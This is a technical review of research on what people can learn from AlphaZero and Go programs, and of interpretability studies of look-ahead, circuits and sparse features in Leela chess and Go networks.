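Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player solved a set of puzzles, which were prototypes of the concepts.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again along with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
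3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or third phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players were not told which puzzles belonged to the same concept or given a verbal description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
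| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. (The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

The players called ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a solution as "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and found one idea hard to spot even after seeing the answer.

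Two of the puzzles belong to a concept on which one player's score rose from zero to two out of four. In the first, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The benefit of this detour appears only later, in one continuation where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but loses otherwise.

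In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays the quiet move Qd2. In one line White later pushes a pawn to b4, although this opens the position around White's own king on b1. The player saw the point of Qd2 but called the idea of b4 "not natural".

### How strong is the evidence of learning?

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, too small for statistical conclusions, but they report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The published counts don't support such a small standard error. If eight concepts improved, three stayed the same, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error is at least 0.32.

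Even with an error of 0.32, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the result might still be significant. A simpler test that counts only the eight gains and two losses gives a p-value of 0.11. Five of the eleven extra puzzles came from the first player. Each concept was tested on only one player, so a hard puzzle in one phase and an easy one in the other could determine whether a concept counts as learned.

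A bigger gap is that the test with grandmasters had no comparison with practice alone. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but all four grandmasters studied solutions for the concepts on which they were later tested. They may have learned a more general lesson, for example that the answer is usually a quiet move rather than the obvious attack. A player who had learned only this would be more likely to find Qc1 and less likely to play Rxh5.

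Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved because they were primed to look for non-obvious ideas, but argue that players at this level do so anyway and are therefore harder to prime. But the first player solved none of the first twelve puzzles, so a general hint could have helped a lot. Mixing the concepts without labels also made it harder to learn any particular one. A better experiment would have some players study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and solve puzzles for another. If they improved just as much, the concepts would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

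The scoring also doesn't show whether the players learned to play better or only to predict AlphaZero. The two are the same if AlphaZero's move is clearly the best, as Schut and colleagues say of Qc1. But the method requires a clear difference only between AlphaZero's line and the inferior line in the constraint, and a grandmaster may prefer a third move that is nearly as good. Researchers could check this by using an independent engine to evaluate the players' moves before and after the lesson, including those that don't match AlphaZero's.

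AlphaZero's move may not suit a human player even if it is objectively best. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It is also trained to play optimally, whereas a human player can aim for positions in which a particular opponent is likely to go wrong or run out of time.

### Does a vector match one idea?

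Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind Qc1 roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They say the concept shared by the bishop and queen puzzles seems to involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description could fit much of good chess, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

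They tried to clarify the concept with a graph that links it to concepts with known names, in this case recapturing pieces and Stockfish's concept of space. Both links fit the puzzles but are about as broad as the verbal description.

Some vectors may only measure how well the player is doing, rather than represent a specific idea. AlphaZero prefers a line because its search predicts a better result from it, so such a vector would tend to satisfy the constraints for the Qc1 line, the bishop line and almost any other good plan. Its prototypes would be positions with strong moves and nothing else in common. Training a student on them would also help it on random positions, and the training did have this effect.

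The comparison with random positions doesn't rule this out. A stricter control would apply the same steps to the value head's direction, or to a vector fitted to a random mixture of plans. If students learned equally well from the resulting prototypes, the teachability filter would not be detecting specific concepts.

The opposite problem is that one plan can involve several concepts. Regrouping the pieces in the Qc1 line may improve the queen's position, restrain Black's pawns and prepare a pawn advance at once. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a single concept to explain each plan. Adding more inferior lines for comparison leaves fewer vectors that fit, but it can't separate ideas that always occur together in the Qc1 line.

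None of these tests changes the network's activations, so they can't show that AlphaZero plays Qc1 because of the vector. To test that, an experimenter could remove the vector's direction from the activations, run the search again, and check whether AlphaZero still chooses Qc1 and whether it still plays normally in unrelated positions.

### What Go players have learned from programs

There is much more data on whether people can learn from self-play programs in general, most of it from Go. *Computers and chess masters* summarises results from Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

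A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, unlike players with access.

Shin and colleagues (2023) found that novel moves by human Go players were associated with better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites work by Shin and colleagues that found a marked increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021. Since 2017, human moves have also matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor much more often. Copying would explain this, and players can copy moves without understanding them.

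*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks at whole positions instead of single moves. It measures how far different parts of the board depend on each other, which it calls *tension*. A program places a stone on a random empty point and uses KataGo to estimate how control of each group and each disputed area changes. The link between two parts is strong if they are close together and control of them tends to change at the same time. Its strength also depends on the number of liberties and the size of the disputed areas.

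The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Two groups with a link of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, while three groups all linked to each other with strength 0.5 have a tension of 1. High tension therefore means a player has to handle several connected fights at once.

Cerioli and colleagues computed the tension of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Today's professionals are closer to the programs' level of tension than their predecessors were. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because higher-ranked players' games have less tension. Beginners' games are tense because beginners constantly fight at close quarters.

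The timing only partly fits the idea that players learned from AlphaGo, because the rise started about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise to earlier tree-search programs, such as Crazy Stone, but a trend in professional games can't show what caused it.

The Go studies do not test the method of Schut and colleagues, because they measure moves and positions rather than activations, and the players had no concept vectors. The players studied with programs by reviewing games and trying out moves. Their results indicate that strong players can learn from a self-trained program without access to its internal computations. An experiment on concept vectors would therefore need to show that players learn more from the vectors than from the same hours spent with the program itself.

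## Look-ahead inside a chess policy network

Schut and colleagues found their concept vectors by comparing lines in AlphaZero's search tree, but a policy network can play strong chess without search. A bot that uses only Leela Chess Zero's policy network, choosing each move in a single pass, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs. Such networks learn to reproduce the results of a search, but they could do so in more than one way.

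The network may choose a move by *pattern recognition*, going straight from features of the current position to a move. For example, it might sacrifice a knight near the enemy king because sacrifices in similar positions tended to work. It may instead use *look-ahead*, in which its representation of a specific future move influences the present choice. It would then sacrifice the knight because of the checkmate that follows. *Search* also requires following several lines of play and comparing where they lead.

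A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so a better test is to disturb only the network's representation of the future move and check whether the network still chooses the sacrifice.

### One token per square

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used a version of Leela that is a *transformer*, a type of network that processes a list of tokens. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn.

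Every layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Leaving out some details, one head changes the activations $h_i$ of square $i$ to

$$h_i+\sum_{j=1}^{64}A_{ij}\,W h_j$$

The matrix $W$ is fixed after training and selects what information to pass on. The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much square $i$ receives from square $j$. These weights depend on the position, and the 64 weights for each receiving square add up to 1. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights per position. After the heads, a small *feed-forward* network processes each square separately.

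The policy head computes a move's logit from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Any information that favours a knight move to g6 must therefore reach g6 or the knight's starting square by the end of the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

This version of Leela learned from searches that an earlier version had run. It normally receives the last eight boards as input, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work from the current board alone. This let them alter a position without inventing a history for it.

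### Choosing the puzzles

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so Rh4, White's second move, is the third move overall.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation. To find the ones most likely to require look-ahead, they used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters compared with 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

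1. The weak network gives each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, so the solution is hard to find.
2. The strong network gives each of these moves at least 50%, so there is a correct line to look for inside it.
3. The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is easy to predict.

The filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. The results therefore mostly describe sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

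### Activation patching

*Activation patching* measures how much one part of a network matters by replacing its activations with those from a different input. It resembles perturbation saliency, except that the change happens inside the network. For the g6 puzzle, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the log odds of Ng6, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.
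2. Make a *corrupted* position, in which a small change to the board makes Ng6 a bad move. Run the network on it and record all the activations.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but at one layer, replace the activations of one square with those from the corrupted position.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how far the log odds of Ng6 fall.
5. Repeat this for every square and layer.

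The corrupted position should not differ too much from the original, or many activations will change for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced the strong network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's log odds for it. From these, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least. The change should then affect a network that looks ahead but not one that relies on simple patterns.

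In the g6 puzzle, the altered square is h6. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, the effect is largest at g6, where the policy head reads the move. In the middle layers, it is largest at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The policy head doesn't use h4 to compute the logit of Ng6, so any influence h4 has on that logit must pass through other squares.

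The same pattern holds across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averages only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Jenner and colleagues later repeated the experiments using the network's predicted chance of winning instead of its choice of move, with similar results.

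The opponent's reply fits the look-ahead account less well. When the reply lands on a different square from the other moves in the line, patching that square has little effect, even though an algorithm that played through the line would need to represent the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

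### Cutting a single connection

Jenner and colleagues next investigated how information moves from h4 to g6. They patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In the g6 puzzle, the relevant weight in this head lets g6 receive information from h4. The corresponding weight is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of all the puzzles.

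They then used *attention ablation*, which sets chosen weights to zero so that no information passes between the corresponding squares in that head. In over a tenth of the puzzles, ablating this single weight cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a future move to the present one. This fits the order in which the squares matter, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

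This is strong evidence for one specific route, but the route isn't critical in most puzzles. Cutting it lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in up to 90% of them. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, cutting the single weight had less effect than cutting the other 4,095, so the head may do something else in those positions.

Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after the future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads in which squares mostly receive information from squares a knight's move away, along with 27 similar heads for bishops and 29 for rooks. One could test the rook heads' role in the g6 puzzle by blocking the information they carry from h4 to every square except d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent Rh4, but these heads could no longer pass on what a rook on h4 would attack.

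Jenner and colleagues ran this experiment on puzzles with lines of more than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Ablating the heads for other piece types, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

### Reading the future move

The final experiment uses a probe modelled on L12H12. Let $t_1$ be the square where the first move lands. The probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on square $y$ as

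$$P(y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

where $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations of the two squares after a given layer, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. In the g6 puzzle, the probe compares g6 with all 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score.

After layer 12, the probe chose the right square in 92% of puzzles it hadn't trained on. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached 15%. The paper's abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move two turns ahead, but the accuracy plot covers only the landing square. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

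The comparison with the random network shows that the probe can't compute the answer from the raw board alone, but not how the trained network obtained the information. A network that marked every square from which a piece could attack the king might also support an accurate probe, even if it never represented a sequence of moves.

### Look-ahead or a better pattern?

All of these measurements are consistent with Leela only recognising patterns. The strong network has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak one, so a puzzle that the weak network fails to solve may still match a pattern the strong one has learned. White's rook can also already reach h4 in the current position. A learned template for "knight sacrifice followed by a rook check on the side of the board" would depend on this fact, so patching h4 would disrupt the template just as it would disrupt look-ahead.

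The ablations make the template explanation less plausible, because the connection in L12H12 follows the landing squares wherever they are on the board, and the piece-movement heads matter only when they match the piece. Templates could explain these results only if there were many of them, all using the same connections, and such a collection would differ little from a general mechanism for the next move. Longer lines make the distinction clearer, since a general mechanism should also work for later moves.

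### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. To compare similar puzzles, it labelled each line by the squares where its moves land, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The moves of the g6 puzzle land on g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. In a line labelled 11223, the opponent captures on the square where each of the player's first two moves landed, and the fifth move lands on a new square.

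The results vary a lot between these groups. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles but almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Patching the output of L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73 in 112 puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 33%. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect.

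The seventh move has a small effect, and a probe predicts its square only slightly better than a probe on a random network does. Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but this counts both players' moves, so the seventh is only the player's fourth. He places the seventh move near the limit of what the network can do. The seven-move puzzles were also selected with looser filters than the others, because few puzzles are that long.

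L12H12 works in a similar way at different points in a line, which is the better evidence for a general mechanism. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the third and first moves. Cruz concludes that the head responds to the relation between successive landing squares, regardless of where they occur in the line. At least one group, 12334, doesn't fit this rule. The mechanism is also specialised, since L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate and another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

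### Two lines at once

Search requires considering more than one line, so Cruz also looked for puzzles where the network's move probabilities are split between two lines. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in both lines at least 70%. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and several other conditions.

Call the two lines A and B. Patching the square where B's third move lands often made the network more likely to play A's first move, and the reverse was also true. This suggests that the network looks ahead along both lines. It doesn't show that the network compares them in any deeper sense, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If A and B are the only serious candidates and have logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, the log odds of A are roughly

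$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\approx z_A-z_B$$

If both moves start at 50% and patching B's third move lowers $z_B$ by 0.4, the probability of A rises to 60%, even if nothing in the network compares the two lines. In these puzzles, L12H12 also mostly passed information within each line, not between them. The findings are consistent with two separate computations that compete only at the output. They are less certain than the main results because Cruz divided the puzzles into groups, and the groups he plotted contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

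Cruz noticed something else about L12H12. It often connected the squares of the correct line even when the network preferred a different move.

### The logit lens

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek study such cases with the *logit lens*, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the final output head to see what the network would choose at that point. This is possible because each layer adds to the existing activations instead of replacing them.

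Leela needs a modified version, because it also rescales the activations after every addition. If $\text{Att}_\ell$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$ and $\text{FF}_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward network, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell=\text{Norm}\left(\alpha h_{\ell-1}+\text{Att}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\right),\qquad h_\ell=\text{Norm}\left(\alpha h'_\ell+\text{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right)$$

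where $\alpha$ is a constant and Norm is the rescaling. To read layer $k$, the lens sets $\text{Att}$ and $\text{FF}$ to zero in every later layer but keeps the rescaling. It then passes the result to the policy head, which gives a probability for each legal move.

The policy head was never trained on such activations, so its output could be meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play each other in a tournament, with each policy always choosing its top move. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

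| Policy read from | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

The moves read from each layer are better than those from the layer before, so the readings carry information. But the moves from the middle layers are still bad, and more than half of the total improvement comes in the last three layers.

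The preferred move can change several times across the layers. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 that leads to checkmate. The sacrifice is the top choice at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layer 9 the top choice is a queen check that loses the queen, with 49%, and at layer 12 it is a quiet rook move, with 52%. The full network gives the sacrifice 88%.

### Solutions that disappear

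In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They give the limits for the weak network as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply, instead of 10% and 50%. They also required the full network to find the rest of the line when given the first moves.

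The forgotten solutions are usually aggressive. 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the correct first moves give check. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in Leela networks of other sizes, but the experiments on their causes cover only this network.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was their criterion for look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism therefore doesn't seem to have failed.

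An intermediate layer may favour the correct move without look-ahead, because early layers favour captures and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions are captures. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move was still ahead at layer 13. They cut the connection between the third and first moves' squares in two heads, L12H12 and L13H3. The correct move lost its lead in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut a different strong connection in each head.

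That is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the 8,648 forgotten ones. Information can also take other routes between the squares, so look-ahead may well have been necessary in many more. But in only a minority of the forgotten puzzles does the experiment directly support the idea that the network computed the solution and then discarded it.

The network's evaluation also complicates the idea that it solves these puzzles internally. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move. The evaluation therefore usually reflects the win once the sacrifice is on the board, but not before. A more cautious interpretation is that look-ahead supports the right move but something else outweighs it.

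### Steering the network towards risk

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the network has learned a general preference for safe play. They measured how much each layer's choice of moves changes Stockfish 8 concepts, and found that early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent, while later layers give more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

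To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they steered the network. For each concept, they computed the average gradient $g$ of the full network's concept score with respect to the activations at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of $g$ to those activations during play:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering and is separate from the constant in the layer equations. With $\alpha=-0.5$, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector and pushes against the concept. The gradients come from positions in ordinary games, so the direction doesn't come from the puzzles.

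The best result came from steering at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. At the strength that worked best overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

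The experiment shows that the network's bias toward safe moves can prevent it from playing these solutions. It is less clear that steering restores a discarded result of look-ahead. With the same intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Steering seems to make the network play riskier moves in general, which most forgotten puzzles reward.

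The choice of concept makes this more likely. Stockfish's score for threats includes pieces that the opponent can capture for free, and a sacrifice often offers such a piece. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats may therefore be close to steering it to sacrifice more. Stockfish's formulas are also only proxies for whatever the network represents, and steering with several other concepts improved the results too. A fairer test of the steered network would include positions in which a tempting sacrifice fails, where caution should help.

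### What the training asked for

Another explanation is that the network did not favor the solution because it was trained to predict the distribution of visits from a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search also favored the quiet move, the network's output would be correct by that target.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The network is trained to match this distribution of visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy at layer 13 was closer to it than the final policy was, so the last layer usually moved the policy away from its training target on these puzzles.

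These positions probably never occurred in training, so training couldn't correct the network's mistake on them. A final layer that discourages sacrifices could still reduce the average error if most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad. The forgotten puzzles would then be the exceptions, which the filters are designed to find.

When Leela plays as a complete program, the search also corrects many of these mistakes. With enough simulations, it explores the sacrifice, reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, and switches to the winning move. On forgotten puzzles, the search would need fewer simulations if it used the policy from layer 13, while on solved puzzles the final layer helps. Someone who examined only L12H12 might predict the sacrifice on both kinds of puzzle, but on forgotten puzzles the network alone would play a quiet move, and the full program could still find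 the win.

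## Features and circuits in Go and chess networks

L12H12 is one of 360 attention heads in its network, so knowing which squares it connects explains only a small part of how the network chooses a move. A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together cause a given behaviour. To find one, researchers usually start with a behaviour whose correct output depends on something simple, and in Go the ladder is a good candidate.

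### Ladders and ladder breakers

Suppose a white stone has one liberty left, so Black threatens to capture it. White can place another stone there, which gives the group two liberties. Black fills one of them and threatens to capture again. As this repeats, the stones form a staircase, called a *ladder*, across the board. At the edge, White runs out of room and Black captures the whole group.

A *ladder breaker* is a white stone already in the ladder's path. When the fleeing white stones reach it, they connect to it, gain liberties and escape. Continuing the ladder is therefore good for Black unless there is a breaker, which can be far from the fight. Many Go programs, including AlphaGo and KataGo, use separate code to work out ladders. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's self-taught successor, receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

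In 2023, researchers looked for the circuit that Leela Zero uses to distinguish ladders with a breaker from ladders without one. They studied the network without search. It has 40 blocks of layers, and the activations after each block form 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The researchers built 50 pairs of artificial positions in which Black can continue a ladder, with a breaker in only one position of each pair. The average log probability of the ladder move was −0.925 without a breaker (a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%).

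### Channels that keep their meaning

Each block adds its result to the activations it receives, so information can stay in the same channel from one block to the next. The researchers checked this with the logit lens. In two sample positions, most of the moves that stood out at block 10 were also the full network's top moves, but the whole distribution came close to the final one only after block 30.

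The policy head's weights showed which channels to examine. Channel 166 feeds strongly into the move scores, and in late blocks it closely resembles the final policy. Channel 24 holds nearly the same pattern, shifted down one row. This leaves the top row free for information about the pass, the only move that has no point on the board.

In the network's weights, the third row from the bottom contributes slightly to the score for passing, so a pass should be more likely in a position whose best moves lie on that row than in the same position rotated. The researchers built such a position, and the network gave the pass two to three times the probability it had in the three rotated versions. Rotating the board makes no difference in Go, so no one would have predicted this from strategy alone.

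### Path patching

To find out which channels matter for the ladder, the researchers ran the network on the position without a breaker and patched in activations from the position with one. They measured

$$\text{effect}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{none}}}{L_{\text{breaker}}-L_{\text{none}}}$$

where $L$ is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 100% means that the patch alone lowers the move's probability as much as a real breaker does. With the averages above, a patch that lowers the log probability from −0.925 to −2.15 has an effect of 50%.

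*Path patching* changes only what a component passes along one chosen route, whereas ordinary patching changes everything that later blocks compute from the patched activations. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with three blocks has $2^3=8$ routes from input to output, and Leela Zero has about a trillion.

Leela Zero sets negative activations to zero after each addition, which makes the routes hard to separate. The researchers therefore rewrote each block's computation $f$ as

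$$\tilde f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x+f(x))-x$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The block's output is then $x+\tilde f(x)$, the same numbers as before but in the form of a sum.

Patching the direct route from a block to the output had almost no effect for blocks before the tenth. But the first five or so blocks had a very large effect through later blocks, so they seem to compute something that those blocks use.

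Most of this effect passes through one channel. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9% and lowered the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to 5.6%. The next largest effect was 15.7%, for channel 244. The patch to channel 118 replaces 1,805 numbers (5 × 361) out of the 3.7 million in all channels of all blocks.

The experiment partly guarantees an early effect. The two positions differ by a single stone, so replacing every channel after the first block would reproduce the entire difference. It is surprising that replacing only one of the 256 channels is nearly enough to do the same.

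Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders, however. When the researchers moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel looked almost the same. It may only register stones along certain diagonals, in which case later blocks must compute whether there is a ladder for those stones to break. It also covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Similar early channels appear to cover the other directions.

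### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation by running the components it leaves out on a different input. If the explanation includes everything that matters, the behaviour should stay nearly the same. The patching measure is a special case. The claim that channel 118 in the first five blocks carries the information about the breaker scores 79.9%, so about a fifth of the effect depends on something else.

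The researchers had less success explaining how the channel gets its content. They traced it to 154 combinations of block and channel, which together recovered only 31.5% of the effect, about two fifths of what channel 118 achieves. A list of 154 components is also of little use without a description of what each one computes. They didn't attempt a circuit for the whole network, which has 10,240 such combinations.

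### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are harder to interpret than channel 118 because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes this to *superposition*, a hypothesised arrangement in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the activations rather than to its own neuron.

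Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent forks, pins and open files. It could use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), respectively. The first neuron is active for both forks and open files, so it has no single meaning. Later layers can still tell the three features apart as long as few are active at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions. It converts the activations $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list:

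$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$, which penalises bad reconstructions and large feature activations. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, which together form a dictionary.

In the example, the open file with strength 1 rebuilds the activations (0.6, 0.8) perfectly, and so does a fork with strength 0.6 combined with a pin with strength 0.8. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the open file and $1.4\lambda$ for the combination, so training favours the open file. That would be a mistake if the network had represented a fork and a pin. Sparsity is an assumption about the network, so the resulting features need separate tests.

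### Sparse replacements for a whole chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how one set of activations produces the next. Lin and colleagues therefore train sparse approximations of the feed-forward networks and the attention heads.

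A *transcoder* imitates a feed-forward network. It takes that network's input $x$ for one square and predicts its output:

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_D z+b_D$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. The encoder $W_E$ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder $W_D$ determines what it adds to the output.

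*Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, imitates the attention heads. An ordinary head can pass many kinds of information between two squares at once, whereas a Lorsa feature passes a single number. Its activation on square $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{64}A_{ij}\,(w_V^{\top}x_j)$$

where $w_V$ turns the activations of square $j$ into one number and $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it reaches square $i$. The feature then adds $z_i$ times a fixed direction to square $i$. Each term of the sum shows how much one square contributed, so an investigator can see where the information came from.

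Every layer has 16,384 features of each type, with 30 of each type active on any square. The total across all layers is 491,520 features. Lin and colleagues trained the features on positions from human games on Lichess, so they may be worse at representing positions that occur only in self-play.

Three chess players rated how consistent each feature's strongest activations were, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The Lorsa score may be too low because the players didn't see which squares the information came from. On a separate complexity scale, the averages were only 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45 respectively, so most of the consistent features seem to represent fairly simple things.

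Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to check their interpretations of about twenty features. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that match the rule, and *recall* is the share of matching squares where the feature is active.

| Feature | Interpretation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, layer 0 | an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Transcoder, layer 6 | an enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
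| Transcoder, layer 14 | the square where the top move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Transcoder, layer 14 | the square that the top move leaves | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Lorsa, layer 7 | squares that a bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Transcoder, layer 1 | the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
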